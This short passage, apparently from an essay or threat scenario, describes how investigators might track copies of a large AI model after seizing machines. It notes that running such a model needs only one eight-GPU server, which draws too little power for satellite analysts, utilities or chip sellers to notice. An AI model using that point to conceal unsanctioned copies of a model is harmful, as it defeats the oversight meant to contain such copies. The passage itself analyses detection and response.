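After that, investigators would be looking for a much smaller operation. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs thousands of chips for training but can run on a single server with eight H200s. Such a server draws about as much power as a few electric kettles, so satellite analysts, utilities and chip sellers would have no reason to notice it. Investigators would still have the seized machines, which might contain another copy of the model along with messages, payment records and logs of outgoing transfers. The records could help them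 identify the people behind the front and trace where the copies went. If they found a copy, they could also test what the model can do and warn the organisations it might attack.
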